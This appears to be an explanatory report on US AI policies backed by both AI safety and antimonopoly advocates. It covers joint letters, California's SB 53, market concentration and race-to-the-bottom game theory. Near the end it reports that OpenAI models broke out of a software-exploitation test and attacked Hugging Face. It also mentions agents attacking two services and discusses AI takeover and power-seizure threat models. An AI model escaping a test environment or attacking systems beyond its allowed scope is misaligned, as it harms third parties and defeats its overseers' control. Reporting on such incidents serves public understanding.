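# Policies backed by both AI safety advocates and antimonopoly advocates

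## The two camps and how their agreement can be measured

In the United States, groups that fear catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence and groups that fight concentrated corporate power have backed several of the same AI policies since 2025. Both opposed a 2025 proposal in Congress, known as the moratorium, to bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Both have supported legal protection for employees who report dangers at AI companies, laws that make developers disclose risks and, in 2026, binding federal safety standards. They disagree about whether developers should need a government licence, whether anyone should be free to publish a powerful model, whether to give up state laws in return for federal ones, and whether rival AI companies may agree among themselves to slow down.

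AI safety advocates are people and groups whose main concern is catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it. Antimonopoly advocates hold that concentrated corporate power harms markets and democracy, and they want it broken up, regulated or prevented. The labels describe each group's main concern, and many individuals hold both views.

### AI safety advocates

The fear that machines might escape human control is as old as computing, but organisations devoted to it are much newer. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, aims to steer powerful technologies away from what it calls "extreme large-scale risks". It now has more than 35 full-time staff in the US and Europe, according to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, by the institute's own Hardin (2026). The subject reached national politics in 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit,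 published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Several hundred AI experts signed it, including the heads of major AI companies.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a lobbying arm, started the same year. It is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that may lobby far more freely than an ordinary charity. Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*, a profile based on tax filings, shows two employees and spending of $139,139 for 2023. The CAIS Action Fund describes its work in national security terms, as maintaining US leadership in AI while guarding against threats from it. The first of the four headline priorities in its *Action Fund Policy Priorities* is more federal investment in American chip manufacturing, and none of the four concerns market power.

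Encode and the Secure AI Project work closer to bill drafting. Sneha Revanur founded and leads Encode, which still appears in some legislative records under its older name, Encode Justice. The Secure AI Project's chief executive previously led policy at the Center for AI Safety, so when all four of these organisations support a measure, their endorsements are not wholly independent.

Safety groups usually ask for tests of dangerous capabilities, published safety plans, prompt reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Some also want the government to have the power to stop a model's development or release. Their funding varies widely. Hardin announced that the Future of Life Institute would spend up to $8 million on an advertising campaign in five states. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied Congress for safety laws, wrote in a public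 appeal that traditional donors would not fund its continued work and that it would close within 30 days without new money. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reported that critics in Silicon Valley and the White House accuse the Future of Life Institute of "AI doomerism" that would hand the lead to China.

### Antimonopoly advocates

American antimonopoly politics goes back to the railway and oil trusts of the nineteenth century and to the Sherman Act of 1890. From the late 1970s, courts and regulators began judging mergers mainly by their effect on prices, and the older concern with power as such faded. It revived in the 2010s around Google, Amazon and Facebook, whose power over sellers, publishers and users was hardly detectable by looking at prices.

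Two organisations specialise in this work: the Open Markets Institute, a think tank that became independent in 2017, and the American Economic Liberties Project, a research and advocacy group that followed in 2020. Max von Thun (2023) made an early version of the Open Markets Institute's case in *Monopoly Power Is the Elephant in the Room in the AI Debate*. He argued that very few companies own the cloud computing, advanced chips and data that a leading model needs. Start-ups therefore trade stakes and privileged access to their models for computing power, as Anthropic did with Amazon and OpenAI with Microsoft, and the incumbents gain more control of the market. Von Thun wanted authorities to block such deals where they are illegal, punish conduct that excludes rivals, and make cloud and model providers treat customers fairly. He also wanted them to consider separating the ownership of cloud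 infrastructure from that of models, and to fund challengers with public money.

The same article shows how far apart the camps then were. Five months after the extinction statement, von Thun predicted that AI giants would use their perceived expertise to distract policymakers with "far-off, improbable risks such as planetary extinction". He treated the safety camp's central worry as a tool of the firms he wanted to restrain, though he was accusing companies and named no safety group.

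Five other groups oppose corporate power as one cause among several:

- Public Citizen, a consumer organisation that Ralph Nader founded in 1971, also works on medicines, trade and money in politics.
- Public Knowledge grew out of fights over copyright and the open internet.
- Demand Progress campaigns on surveillance and civil liberties as well as on monopoly.
- The Economic Security Project began with guaranteed incomes and later added antimonopoly work.
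- The Tech Oversight Project is the hardest to place. It exists to rein in the largest technology companies, which makes it nearly a specialist, but children's safety online takes up much of its effort.

The distinction between specialists and other groups matters when inferring why a group supports a policy. If the Open Markets Institute endorses an AI safety rule, it very probably does so because of the antimonopoly argument. Public Citizen might endorse the same rule purely as consumer protection, as it would a rule on car brakes, without considering market structure.

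### The terms in dispute

*Preemption* is when federal law overrides state law. Congress can preempt completely, so states can add nothing, or it can set a *federal floor*, a minimum standard that states can exceed. The choice matters a lot for AI because states have so far acted where Congress has not. The Future of Life Institute (2025) argued that both Republican and Democratic states would have to keep filling the gap until strong federal standards exist.

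A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Legislators need a measurable definition, and they have mostly used the computing power spent on training. California's SB 53, a 2025 bill on the largest models, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The bill puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Business groups objected that a small developer can build a dangerous model too. The revenue threshold partly addresses the opposite complaint, which von Thun had made about AI rules in general, that regulation can drive out small firms and strengthen incumbents.

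Under *licensing*, a developer needs government permission to train or release certain models. A *disclosure duty* is much lighter because the developer needs no approval. It must only publish or report how it assesses and manages risk, and report serious incidents.

*Open weights* means publishing a model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can run and modify it. In its analysis of SB 53, the California committee noted that outsiders can inspect an open system but can also alter it for harmful ends, while a closed system is harder to abuse but not open to independent scrutiny. Antimonopoly advocates are likely to see open weights as a way around the dominant firms, while safety advocates are likely to worry that nobody can take back a release.

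*Regulatory capture* occurs when companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Both camps use the phrase as an accusation, though they may be objecting to different things, either weak rules that let a company put the public at risk or demanding rules that only a rich company can afford to meet. An *antitrust exemption* allows competitors to make agreements that antitrust law might otherwise forbid, such as a joint pause in training.

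### Three grades of evidence

*Joint backing* means support for the same measure by at least one group from each camp. The evidence for it comes in three strengths.

Co-sponsoring a bill is the strongest sign of agreement. In Congress a sponsor is a legislator, as Micheli explains in *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills* (2024), but in California an outside group can also be one. The California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms* defines a sponsor as the legislator, private individual or group who "develops a measure and advocates its passage". This takes a lot of work, and LeBov and Micheli, in *Sponsoring a Bill in the California Legislature* (2023), warn lobbyists that they and their client will in effect become an extension of the legislator's staff. *Groups as Lawmakers* (Kroeger, 2022) found that 40% of the bills introduced in California between 1993 and 2014 had an outside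 sponsor, as did over 60% of those that became law.

The three co-sponsors of SB 53 were Encode Justice and the Secure AI Project, which are safety groups, and Economic Security California Action, the state affiliate of the Economic Security Project. Their co-sponsorship is good evidence that they worked together for months. Groups can't co-sponsor a bill in Congress in this way, so the best public sign of their cooperation there is usually a letter.

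A shared letter or declaration is the middle grade. Each organisation has accepted the same text, alongside named others, on a known date. The effort behind that acceptance varies. Hardin reports that a coalition wrote the *Pro-Human AI Declaration* over several in-person workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it. Later endorsers only had to add their names.

Separate endorsements of the same measure are the weakest grade of agreement, since the groups may never have spoken to each other. For example, the Future of Life Institute and Tech Oversight California both appear in the committee's list of registered supporters of SB 53. Counting names on such a list is a poor way to measure a coalition. This one also includes Anthropic, one of the companies the bill would regulate, and three of its more than fifty entries are Encode under different versions of its name. The committee also warned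 that some positions might be out of date, because legislators had amended the bill the week before.

Even a signature on a shared letter doesn't show why the signer supports a policy. In Encode's release about SB 53, one supporter praised the bill's plan for a public computing cluster, a resource that "a tiny handful of wealthy tech companies" now enjoys. In the same release, Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project valued the insight the bill would give into developers' safety practices. Both wanted the bill to pass, but if a legislator had offered to drop the computing cluster, their responses might have shown how much they agreed.

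Signing a joint letter also takes almost no effort, so a signature does not show how high the measure ranks among a group's priorities or whether the group will spend any money or staff time on it. Whoever drafts the letter also has a reason to leave out anything that would lose a signatory. The September 2026 letter to the Senate, which called for binding federal standards, contains nothing about licences, open weights or antitrust exemptions, three of the subjects on which the camps disagree.

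### Who signed what

Three documents allow a comparison over fifteen months. In June 2025, 22 groups wrote in support of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill by the Republican senator Chuck Grassley, whose office published their names. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a set of principles from March of that year, has a far longer and looser list of supporters, which this report uses as it stood in May. The third document is the September letter, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published with the names of 20 organisations.

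| Organisation | Type | Whistleblower letter, June 2025 | Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Senate letter, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Safety | No | No | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute | Safety | No | Yes | Yes |
| Encode | Safety | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Secure AI Project | Safety | Yes | No | Yes |
| Open Markets Institute | Antimonopoly specialist | No | No | No |
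| American Economic Liberties Project | Antimonopoly specialist | No | No | No |
| Public Citizen | Wider agenda | No | Yes | Yes |
| Demand Progress | Wider agenda | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tech Oversight Project | Wider agenda | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Economic Security Project | Wider agenda | No | Yes | Yes |
| Public Knowledge | Wider agenda | Yes | No | Yes |

The table counts affiliated legal entities as one organisation. For example, Demand Progress signed the declaration through its Education Fund and the Senate letter through Demand Progress Action. The table excludes people who signed as individuals, including several Center for AI Safety staff members who endorsed the declaration.

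All four safety groups and all five groups with wider agendas signed the September letter, whereas five of the nine had signed the whistleblower letter. The increase may reflect a growing coalition. The signatories cited that summer's incidents with AI agents and accounts from whistleblowers as reasons to act. But the three documents also deal with different subjects, and a group that works on consumer safety has an obvious reason to sign one and not another.

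The two specialists signed none of the three. They are also not on the list of SB 53's supporters, though this is less surprising for national organisations. Their absence doesn't prove that they were opposed. Perhaps nobody asked them, they avoid joint letters, or they had other work that month. Lack of relevance is a weaker explanation for the declaration, since one of its five themes is the concentration of power and one of its principles rejects AI monopolies outright. But endorsing it also meant taking positions on family life, legal personhood for AI and a ban on superintelligence, and a competition think tank might well have no settled view on any of these.

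All three documents therefore count as joint backing if the antimonopoly camp includes groups like Public Citizen, and none does if it includes only the specialists. The wider definition is more useful because these groups campaign against corporate concentration and bring members and lobbyists. However, their signatures show only that organisations opposed to monopoly will support AI safety measures, not whether they do so because they oppose monopoly. What antimonopoly advocates have written about AI in their own name is better evidence of their reasons.

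## What antimonopoly advocates want from AI policy

Antimonopoly advocates want governments to treat much of the AI industry as they once treated railways and telephone networks: as a service that other businesses can't do without, and whose owners shouldn't be free to choose which of those businesses succeed. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper by the law professors Narechania and Sitaraman, makes this case in detail. It divides the industry into four layers, each dependent on those below it: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. It argues that a few companies control the lower layers and can use that control to dominate the rest.

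### From chips to chatbots

Narechania and Sitaraman put Nvidia's share of the graphics chips that AI developers use at 80 to 95 percent. Nvidia designs the chips and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Samsung is the only other company that makes chips as small and powerful. Making the smallest chips also requires machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, sells, for up to $200 million each.

Most developers rent their computing power because data centres cost too much to build. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held two-thirds of the global cloud market in 2024, according to the Open Markets Institute's *Submission to the Office of Science and Technology Policy’s Request for Information* (2025). Customers find it hard to switch providers because their engineers know one system, their software runs on it, and some providers charge a fee to take data out. Narechania and Sitaraman cite businesses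 for which even a 20% discount would not justify switching.

Models are expensive to train. The first popular product also collects its users' queries, which help to improve it, and the improvements bring in more users. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore expected that in many fields only one or a few *foundation models*, the general-purpose models on which others build, would survive.

Developers of AI applications often depend on a supplier that is also a rival, although applications look much more competitive because new ones appear constantly. A model company can sell access to an independent developer, then launch a competing application and give it better terms or earlier access to new versions of the model. Lawyers call this *self-preferencing*. Cloud providers can also copy a customer's product, as several firms have accused Amazon of doing, and investors may then avoid start-ups whose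 products a large company could copy.

Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden, added distribution to the list in *Lina Khan on AI and More* (Krugman, 2026), an interview with the economist Paul Krugman. Most people reach AI through products that Google, Apple or Microsoft already control, and Khan said Google had used Chrome and its search engine to give its own AI services an advantage. She also pointed out that companies that sell computing power have a conflict of interest, because they earn more when models use a lot of it and so may have little reason to make models efficient.

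Investments like those von Thun criticised tie the layers together. *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026) describes the 2024 terms of Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic. Anthropic agreed to use Amazon as its "primary" cloud provider and to develop future models on Amazon's chips, and Amazon agreed to offer Anthropic's models to its cloud customers. Khan told Krugman that the terms of many such partnerships were murky, and that the FTC had wanted to know whether they gave existing monopolists control over a start-up's strategic decisions.

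### How closed the market is

Barnett, a law professor and one of the main critics of this account, thinks such deals let newcomers enter the market. A leading model costs billions of dollars to build and run, more than venture capitalists will usually risk on a company without profits. If regulators discouraged cloud companies from funding developers, Barnett argues, only the largest companies could afford to develop models.

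This reflects an old dispute in antitrust economics. A company with a monopoly on an essential input can already set the price that earns it the most money. Taking over the next stage of production wouldn't let it profit from raising prices further, because it would lose more in sales than it gained. On this reasoning, a monopolist that expands into a neighbouring market probably does so to cut costs or improve the product. Barnett accepts, as an important exception, that a company may expand to cut equally efficient rivals off from supplies or customers, as the US government accused Microsoft of doing to the browser maker Netscape.

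Barnett's best evidence that the AI deals don't shut anyone out is Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. Microsoft began as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. In January 2025 it gave up exclusivity but kept a right of first refusal, which it dropped in October. OpenAI has since bought computing from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, so it is hard to argue that Microsoft had captured it. But OpenAI had more bargaining power than almost any other start-up, and regulators in the United States, Britain and the European Union had all taken an interest in the partnership. A smaller company that regulators weren't watching might not have got out of an exclusive deal so easily.

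Other critics stress the number of competitors. *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line*, published on Truth on the Market, the International Center for Law and Economics' blog, calls the market a "street fight" and notes that OpenAI, its most visible consumer leader, is not one of the old giants. It warns that keeping big technology companies out would protect the firms now in front. ITIF's *Antitrust and AI Key Takeaways From My Congressional Testimony* (2025) adds that American companies also face Chinese rivals. Abbott (2026), in *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance*, questions whether data is much of an obstacle, arguing that an entry cost matters to antitrust only if it keeps rivals out for a long time.

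The available market shares support each side in part. Barnett cites figures from StatCounter, which tracks web traffic, for American chatbot use in December 2025:

- ChatGPT had about 75%.
- Microsoft's Copilot had 9.4%.
- Perplexity had 7.4%.
- Google's Gemini had almost 6%.

OpenAI, a newcomer, had beaten Google, which invented much of the underlying technology. But OpenAI had three-quarters of the market, and Copilot also used its technology. These positions can change quickly, and by July 2026 Khan was complaining about Google's gains.

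There is less disagreement about the lower layers. Barnett's own survey finds fewer competitors in chips and cloud computing than in applications, though it notes that Nvidia now faces competition from AMD and from chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Barnett considers this healthy rivalry, but Narechania and Sitaraman worry that it could replace one powerful supplier with a few giants that each own both chips and clouds, so a new entrant would have to build both.

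The antimonopoly premise therefore looks strong for chips and cloud computing, although most of the market-share figures date from 2024 or earlier. It looks weaker for models, because Barnett lists more than a dozen companies with general-purpose models in 2025, many more than the one or few that Narechania and Sitaraman thought likely in many fields. The case for regulating cloud providers can still hold, because all of those developers need computing power.

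### Rules in advance

Antitrust law mostly works through lawsuits after a company has misbehaved. Narechania and Sitaraman want to keep those lawsuits but don't think they are enough. A case can take years and binds only one defendant. The companies with the most reason to sue may depend on the defendant for chips or computing power. Courts have also made some cases very hard to win. Someone who accuses a company of selling below cost to destroy a rival must show that the company could later recover its losses. The Supreme Court has also held that AT&T had no duty to offer competing internet providers workable wholesale prices.

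They also fear that regulators will wait too long. While a technology is new, regulators know too little about it to act with confidence, and by the time they know enough, its owners may be too powerful to regulate. Many competition officials believe this has already happened once, and *Antitrust & AI supply chains* reports that they admit their agencies missed or underestimated the forces that produced today's technology giants. The AI Now Institute's *Aggressively Weaponizing Scaled Assets to Lock In Absolute Advantage* quotes a 2024 speech in which Rebecca Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, called the earlier inaction "a policy choice."

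Narechania and Sitaraman draw most of their remedies from the law of railways, telephones and other utilities.

| Remedy | What it means | Possible use in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Structural separation | A company may not own businesses at certain different stages of a supply chain | Cloud companies could not also sell models or applications |
| Non-discrimination and equal access | A company must serve all comers on the same terms as its own divisions | Cloud providers would publish uniform prices |
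| Rate regulation | A regulator sets or limits prices | A dominant provider could not charge every customer too much |
| Interoperability | Competing systems must work together | An application could switch easily between companies' models |
| Public option | A government service competes with private ones | Researchers and start-ups could use a public cloud |
| Cooperative governance | A firm's users own and control it | Universities and nonprofits could run a shared research cloud |
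| Industrial policy | Public money shapes an industry | Chip subsidies could favour challengers over dominant firms |

Structural separation is the most drastic of these policies, but compliance with it is the easiest to check. A 1906 law barred American railways from carrying the goods of companies in which they had a stake, so an inspector only had to find out whether the railway owned a share. Equal-access rules leave a company intact, but a regulator then has to monitor its prices and its treatment of customers, who may be afraid to complain about a supplier they need.

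The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of AI companies, goes further. Its *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* calls for *bright-line rules*, which forbid certain conduct outright so that nobody has to wait for harm and then sue. These rules would stop the largest cloud companies from favouring their own products. It also suggests that separation might bar chip designers from investing in AI developers. Such a ban would greatly affect Nvidia, which by Barnett's count invested in 61 AI companies between July 2019 and December 2025.

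Barnett compares early intervention to arresting people for crimes they have not yet committed. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* objects that flat bans on mergers or business practices would also block useful ones, and that ordinary antitrust suits can deal with real abuses. Whether to intervene early depends largely on which mistakes are easier to repair. Wrongly blocking a partnership may deprive a start-up of funding and consumers of a product, but Narechania and Sitaraman think the concentration that results from wrongly allowing one could be almost impossible to undo. Even so, they would not yet separate chips from cloud computing, because combining the two may have technical benefits.

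The Open Markets Institute proposed a similar programme to the White House in March 2025, when officials asked for advice on a national AI Action Plan. It wanted the government to regulate cloud computing as a public utility, build public computing capacity and use existing merger law against partnerships as well as mergers. It said enforcers might force a company to sell its cloud business if they found monopolistic behaviour. The Institute also asked for stronger copyright protection and warned about censorship, noting that Amazon had cut off WikiLeaks and the right-wing social network Parler.

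This programme barely addresses catastrophic risk. In its submission, the institute does not ask for tests for dangerous capabilities or reports of serious incidents. It mentions "safe AI models" as one of the choices that consumers lose when a few companies control a market, and it warns that dependence on those companies leaves whole societies open to attack. Narechania and Sitaraman come a little closer to safety advocates' concerns. They note that a flaw in a dominant model would spread to every application built on it, and that a government worried about misuse could regulate the cloud and model companies that all users rely on.

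### Suspicion of safety policy

Many antimonopoly advocates also distrust safety policy. Von Thun complains that talk of extinction is a distraction. The AI Now Institute argues that in 2023 such fears often "eclipsed" the damage from corporate control of AI and distracted governments from enforcing existing laws. It also objects that most safety efforts were voluntary and led by industry, and that government safety institutes worked on their standards with companies such as Anthropic.

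AI Now seems to want binding rules, and to distrust safety work mainly when companies run it themselves. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that regulation was essential. Fifteen months later the company opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed documentation and review requirements on developers of the most advanced models. AI Now criticises the industry for fighting even this limited bill.

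The other complaint is regulatory capture. Speaking of AI regulation in general, Khan told Krugman there was "a very serious risk" of it, because the largest firms had the access to the White House to obtain rules that favoured them over start-ups. In September 2026, others made the same complaint about AI safety specifically, after the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that leading companies coordinate a slowdown.

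*Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026), published in the progressive magazine *The American Prospect*, described the public mood as "mass panic" and the companies' plans as "cartelization". It suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI were spending money so fast that finances might be the real reason they wanted to slow down. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". *A Reminder From Lina Khan* (Wright, 2026) reported that Alvaro Bedoya, a former FTC commissioner, had dismissed the extinction claim itself as a "hyperbolic strawman".

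A company's motives are weak evidence about the danger, though. A slowdown could benefit Anthropic financially and still be wise. Wimbish and Dayen themselves mention a report that OpenAI's AI agents had attacked two software services, and antimonopoly advocates say they want governments to address present harms like this.

They proposed applying existing laws instead of passing new ones. In a post that Wright quotes, Khan had just explained how this might work. She wrote that officials can already charge companies and their chief executives over "dangerous, unvetted, or defective products". She also cited *FTC v. Keppel*, a 1934 Supreme Court case about a company that sold children sweets with an element of gambling. Competitors who thought this wrong had to copy it or lose business, and the Court held that the FTC could forbid it as an unfair method of competition. Khan argued that the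 same law could apply to an AI developer that behaves dangerously, knowing that this may push its rivals to do the same.

This argument is much better than Bedoya's because it doesn't require anyone to dismiss the risk. It treats the race to the bottom that safety advocates fear as a competition offence. But it needs willing enforcers, and AI Now reports that the Trump administration dismissed Democratic FTC commissioners and cut the staff who restrain dominant companies. Narechania and Sitaraman's objections to lawsuits are also stronger if the harm is irreversible. The FTC can order a company to stop an unfair practice before a disaster happens, but it would first have to decide which ways of training or releasing a model are too dangerous, and competition law provides no ready answer.

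## What AI safety advocates want, and their view of competition

AI safety advocates think AI companies are under the same pressure as the sweet-makers in Khan's example. They want developers to hold back any system until there is good evidence that its risks are tolerable, even if that means abandoning a project. This takes time and money, and they doubt a company in a close race will spend enough of either. Many of them therefore see competition between the leading developers as part of the danger, whereas antimonopoly advocates mostly worry that there is too little competition.

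### Why a careful company might cut corners

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) set out the argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written while all three worked at OpenAI. They start with the good reasons companies normally have for making safe products: customers pay less for dangerous ones, victims sue, and regulators fine them. Drug companies also want to be first to market, but these pressures keep their safety standards at a level most people accept.

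These pressures are weaker in AI. Buyers can't judge how safe a complex model is, and even its developers can't reliably predict how it will fail. Much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product. A company also can't pay more in damages than it owns, so the threat of lawsuits gives it little reason to guard against the worst outcomes. And if the first big failure is irreversible, nobody can wait to see which products are dangerous.

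Competition then makes speed more valuable. This table illustrates Askell and colleagues' two-company game with invented payoffs. Each cell gives company A's payoff first and company B's second.

| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| **A cuts corners** | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

If A is sure that B will be careful, A does best by being careful too, getting 10 instead of 8. But if B cuts corners, A gets nothing by being careful. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B being careful. On average, being careful is worth 10*p* to A, and cutting corners is worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so being careful is better only if *p* is more than two-thirds. If *p* is 60%, being careful is worth 6 and cutting corners is worth 6.4, so A cuts corners. B reasons the same way, so both get 4 when they could have had 10.

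More trust would solve this version of the game. But suppose getting ahead of a careful rival is worth 12 instead of 8. Cutting corners is then better for A whatever B does, so more trust wouldn't help. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Askell and colleagues argue that close rivals make the problem worse, because each has more to gain from cutting corners while the other is careful.

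A law can change the payoffs. If a company that cuts corners expects to lose an average of 5 in fines, then even in the prisoner's dilemma it does better by being careful. Against a careful rival, it gets 7 by cutting corners and 10 by being careful. Against a rival that cuts corners, it gets −1 by cutting corners and 0 by being careful. Each company therefore does best by being careful, whether or not it trusts the other. But if the fine is 20, the regulator has to catch one offender in four to make the average loss 5, which is hard if it can't see inside the companies.

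The game is much simpler than the real industry. Companies can be careful to different degrees, and they deal with each other repeatedly, so they can punish a rival that breaks its word. Being first may also be worth less than they think, since latecomers can learn from a leader's mistakes. Askell and colleagues accept that it is an open question whether AI development will work like the game at all.

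Some testimony from inside the companies fits the theory. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he said that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). That belief is also convenient for people who are well paid to do the work. A company can sometimes slow down alone. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work while Anthropic argued that its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026), but neither company stopped developing AI.

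This argument applies only to some kinds of competition. Askell and colleagues point out that a price war is also a collective action problem, since the companies would all earn more if they agreed to stop, but customers benefit from the lower prices. Antitrust law exists to protect that kind of competition. Pollution is a collective action problem too, but it harms the public. Safety advocates fear that AI companies are competing in a similarly harmful way, by saving money and time on precautions that protect everyone else.

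### Fewer developers, or only one

If close rivals are the problem, one answer is to have fewer of them, because a developer with a long lead can stop to run tests without losing first place. In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. AGI usually means AI that can learn effectively across a very wide range of tasks.

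The number of developers also matters because it may take only one reckless company to cause a disaster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls this the "unilateralist's curse". If each developer independently had, for example, a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 14% with three developers and about 64% with twenty. Many developers may also be harder for regulators to police than a few. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for lawmakers, lists this as one of the standard trade-offs of decentralising the industry.

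Rivalry between countries makes the problem worse, since a national regulator can restrain companies at home but not a foreign government. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind another power seemed intolerable. Some advocates therefore want a single international project. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers such a project as one possible successor to a treaty restricting AI development. The participants could decide together how much to spend on safety, because no rival would be about to overtake them. The paper acknowledges that the project would need cooperation between states that may be unprecedented, and that it could become very powerful compared with any one of its members.

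Askell and colleagues note that a company able to keep out all competitors would probably have weaker market incentives to develop responsibly. The case for having only one project therefore depends heavily on who supervises it.

### Whether rivals make each other safer

Many people outside the safety camp think this reasoning is backwards, and that more participants would make AI safer. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, takes the risk of catastrophe seriously but argues that "safety is error correction". Medicine and aviation improved because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. In AI, university researchers have little access to the most advanced systems, and a few private companies decide who may study what. Konwinski wants public and philanthropic money to fund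 a research commons with enough computing power for frontier work.

Some theoretical work supports the idea that competition improves safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. Those firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. But the provider may invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full value its safety work creates.

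Safety advocates can reply that Tsoy's model covers toxic or incorrect answers and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. In one example, a travel agency's chatbot gives customers bad legal advice, which hurts the agency's reputation and gives it a reason to fix the chatbot. A company can't learn from a catastrophe in the same way. The competitors in Tsoy's model are also customers of an AI provider, while safety advocates are mainly worried about races between providers.

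Konwinski's argument is harder to answer, because outside scrutiny does find mistakes. But independent auditors could provide much of that scrutiny without adding another competitor, if the law gave them access. Relying on rivals to do it has been disappointing so far. According to *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's models, but the plan covered only public models. Auditors need expertise, however, and if almost everyone who understands frontier models works for the companies that make them, a research commons might be the best way to train independent auditors.

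### The fear that someone will seize power

Other safety advocates think that a single winner would be a catastrophe even if its AI did exactly what it was told. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, which advises people on high-impact careers, ranks this risk among the world's most pressing problems. 80,000 Hours still ranks a takeover by AI itself first, but the guide notes that some of the same dynamics could let the people who control AI take over.

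Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, compares a dominant AGI project to the ring in Tolkien's novels that corrupts those who wield it. Cotton-Barratt argues that most people and organisations behave fairly well partly because others reward good behaviour and punish bad. Someone with enough power can ignore these rewards and punishments, hears less criticism, and can more easily excuse each further step. A very powerful project would also attract people who want power. Everyone else would live at its mercy, which Cotton-Barratt considers bad even if it treats them kindly.

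Cotton-Barratt's partial remedy, "Three Rings", is to have several projects that would have to compete for customers. Those customers would gain capable AI of their own and could demand evidence that the systems were safe and not secretly loyal to their developers. If one project behaved badly, the others could punish it. Cotton-Barratt also considers a single project that trains the best model and lets many companies adapt and sell it, but worries about who would guarantee those companies equal treatment. Narechania and Sitaraman's equal-access rules address the same problem.

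Cotton-Barratt, whose essay is deliberately one-sided, concedes that decentralised development may make it harder to maintain high safety standards. Three projects could also collude. If they didn't, they might be the kind of close rivals that Askell and colleagues expect to cut corners on safety. Reducing one danger can therefore increase the other, unless something besides goodwill keeps all three projects careful.

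Counting developers is also a poor way to measure how well a country has divided power. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on how AI could weaken civilian control of government, draws on research about coups. Rulers need armed forces but also fear them, and AI can similarly make a state more capable while leaving its leaders dependent on the companies that supply it. Dividing military power among several forces has traditionally made coups harder, but the paper argues that dividing computing among several suppliers helps only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery. A government with three AI suppliers, for example, gains little protection if all three run on the same company's servers. This is one reason a safety advocate might care about concentration in cloud computing.

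Some proposed checks don't require more developers. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in a December 2025 interview that several branches of government should have access to the best AI systems, so that a president, for instance, would not have a large advantage over Congress and the courts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues, against both sides of this dispute, that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe. Anyone who predicts disaster from concentration still has to explain why elections, courts and other means of correction would fail.

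### From voluntary commitments to binding law

In 2019 Askell and colleagues put much of their hope in cooperation between companies. They already had evidence that such cooperation works best when a regulator supports it. The nuclear industry's inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's voluntary safety programme, perhaps because it works with a government agency that can impose penalties.

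The events of 2026 made voluntary cooperation look much weaker. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test of their ability to exploit vulnerable software and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. The immediate damage was limited. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses several problems behind the incident, including difficult tasks that gave the models no safe way out.

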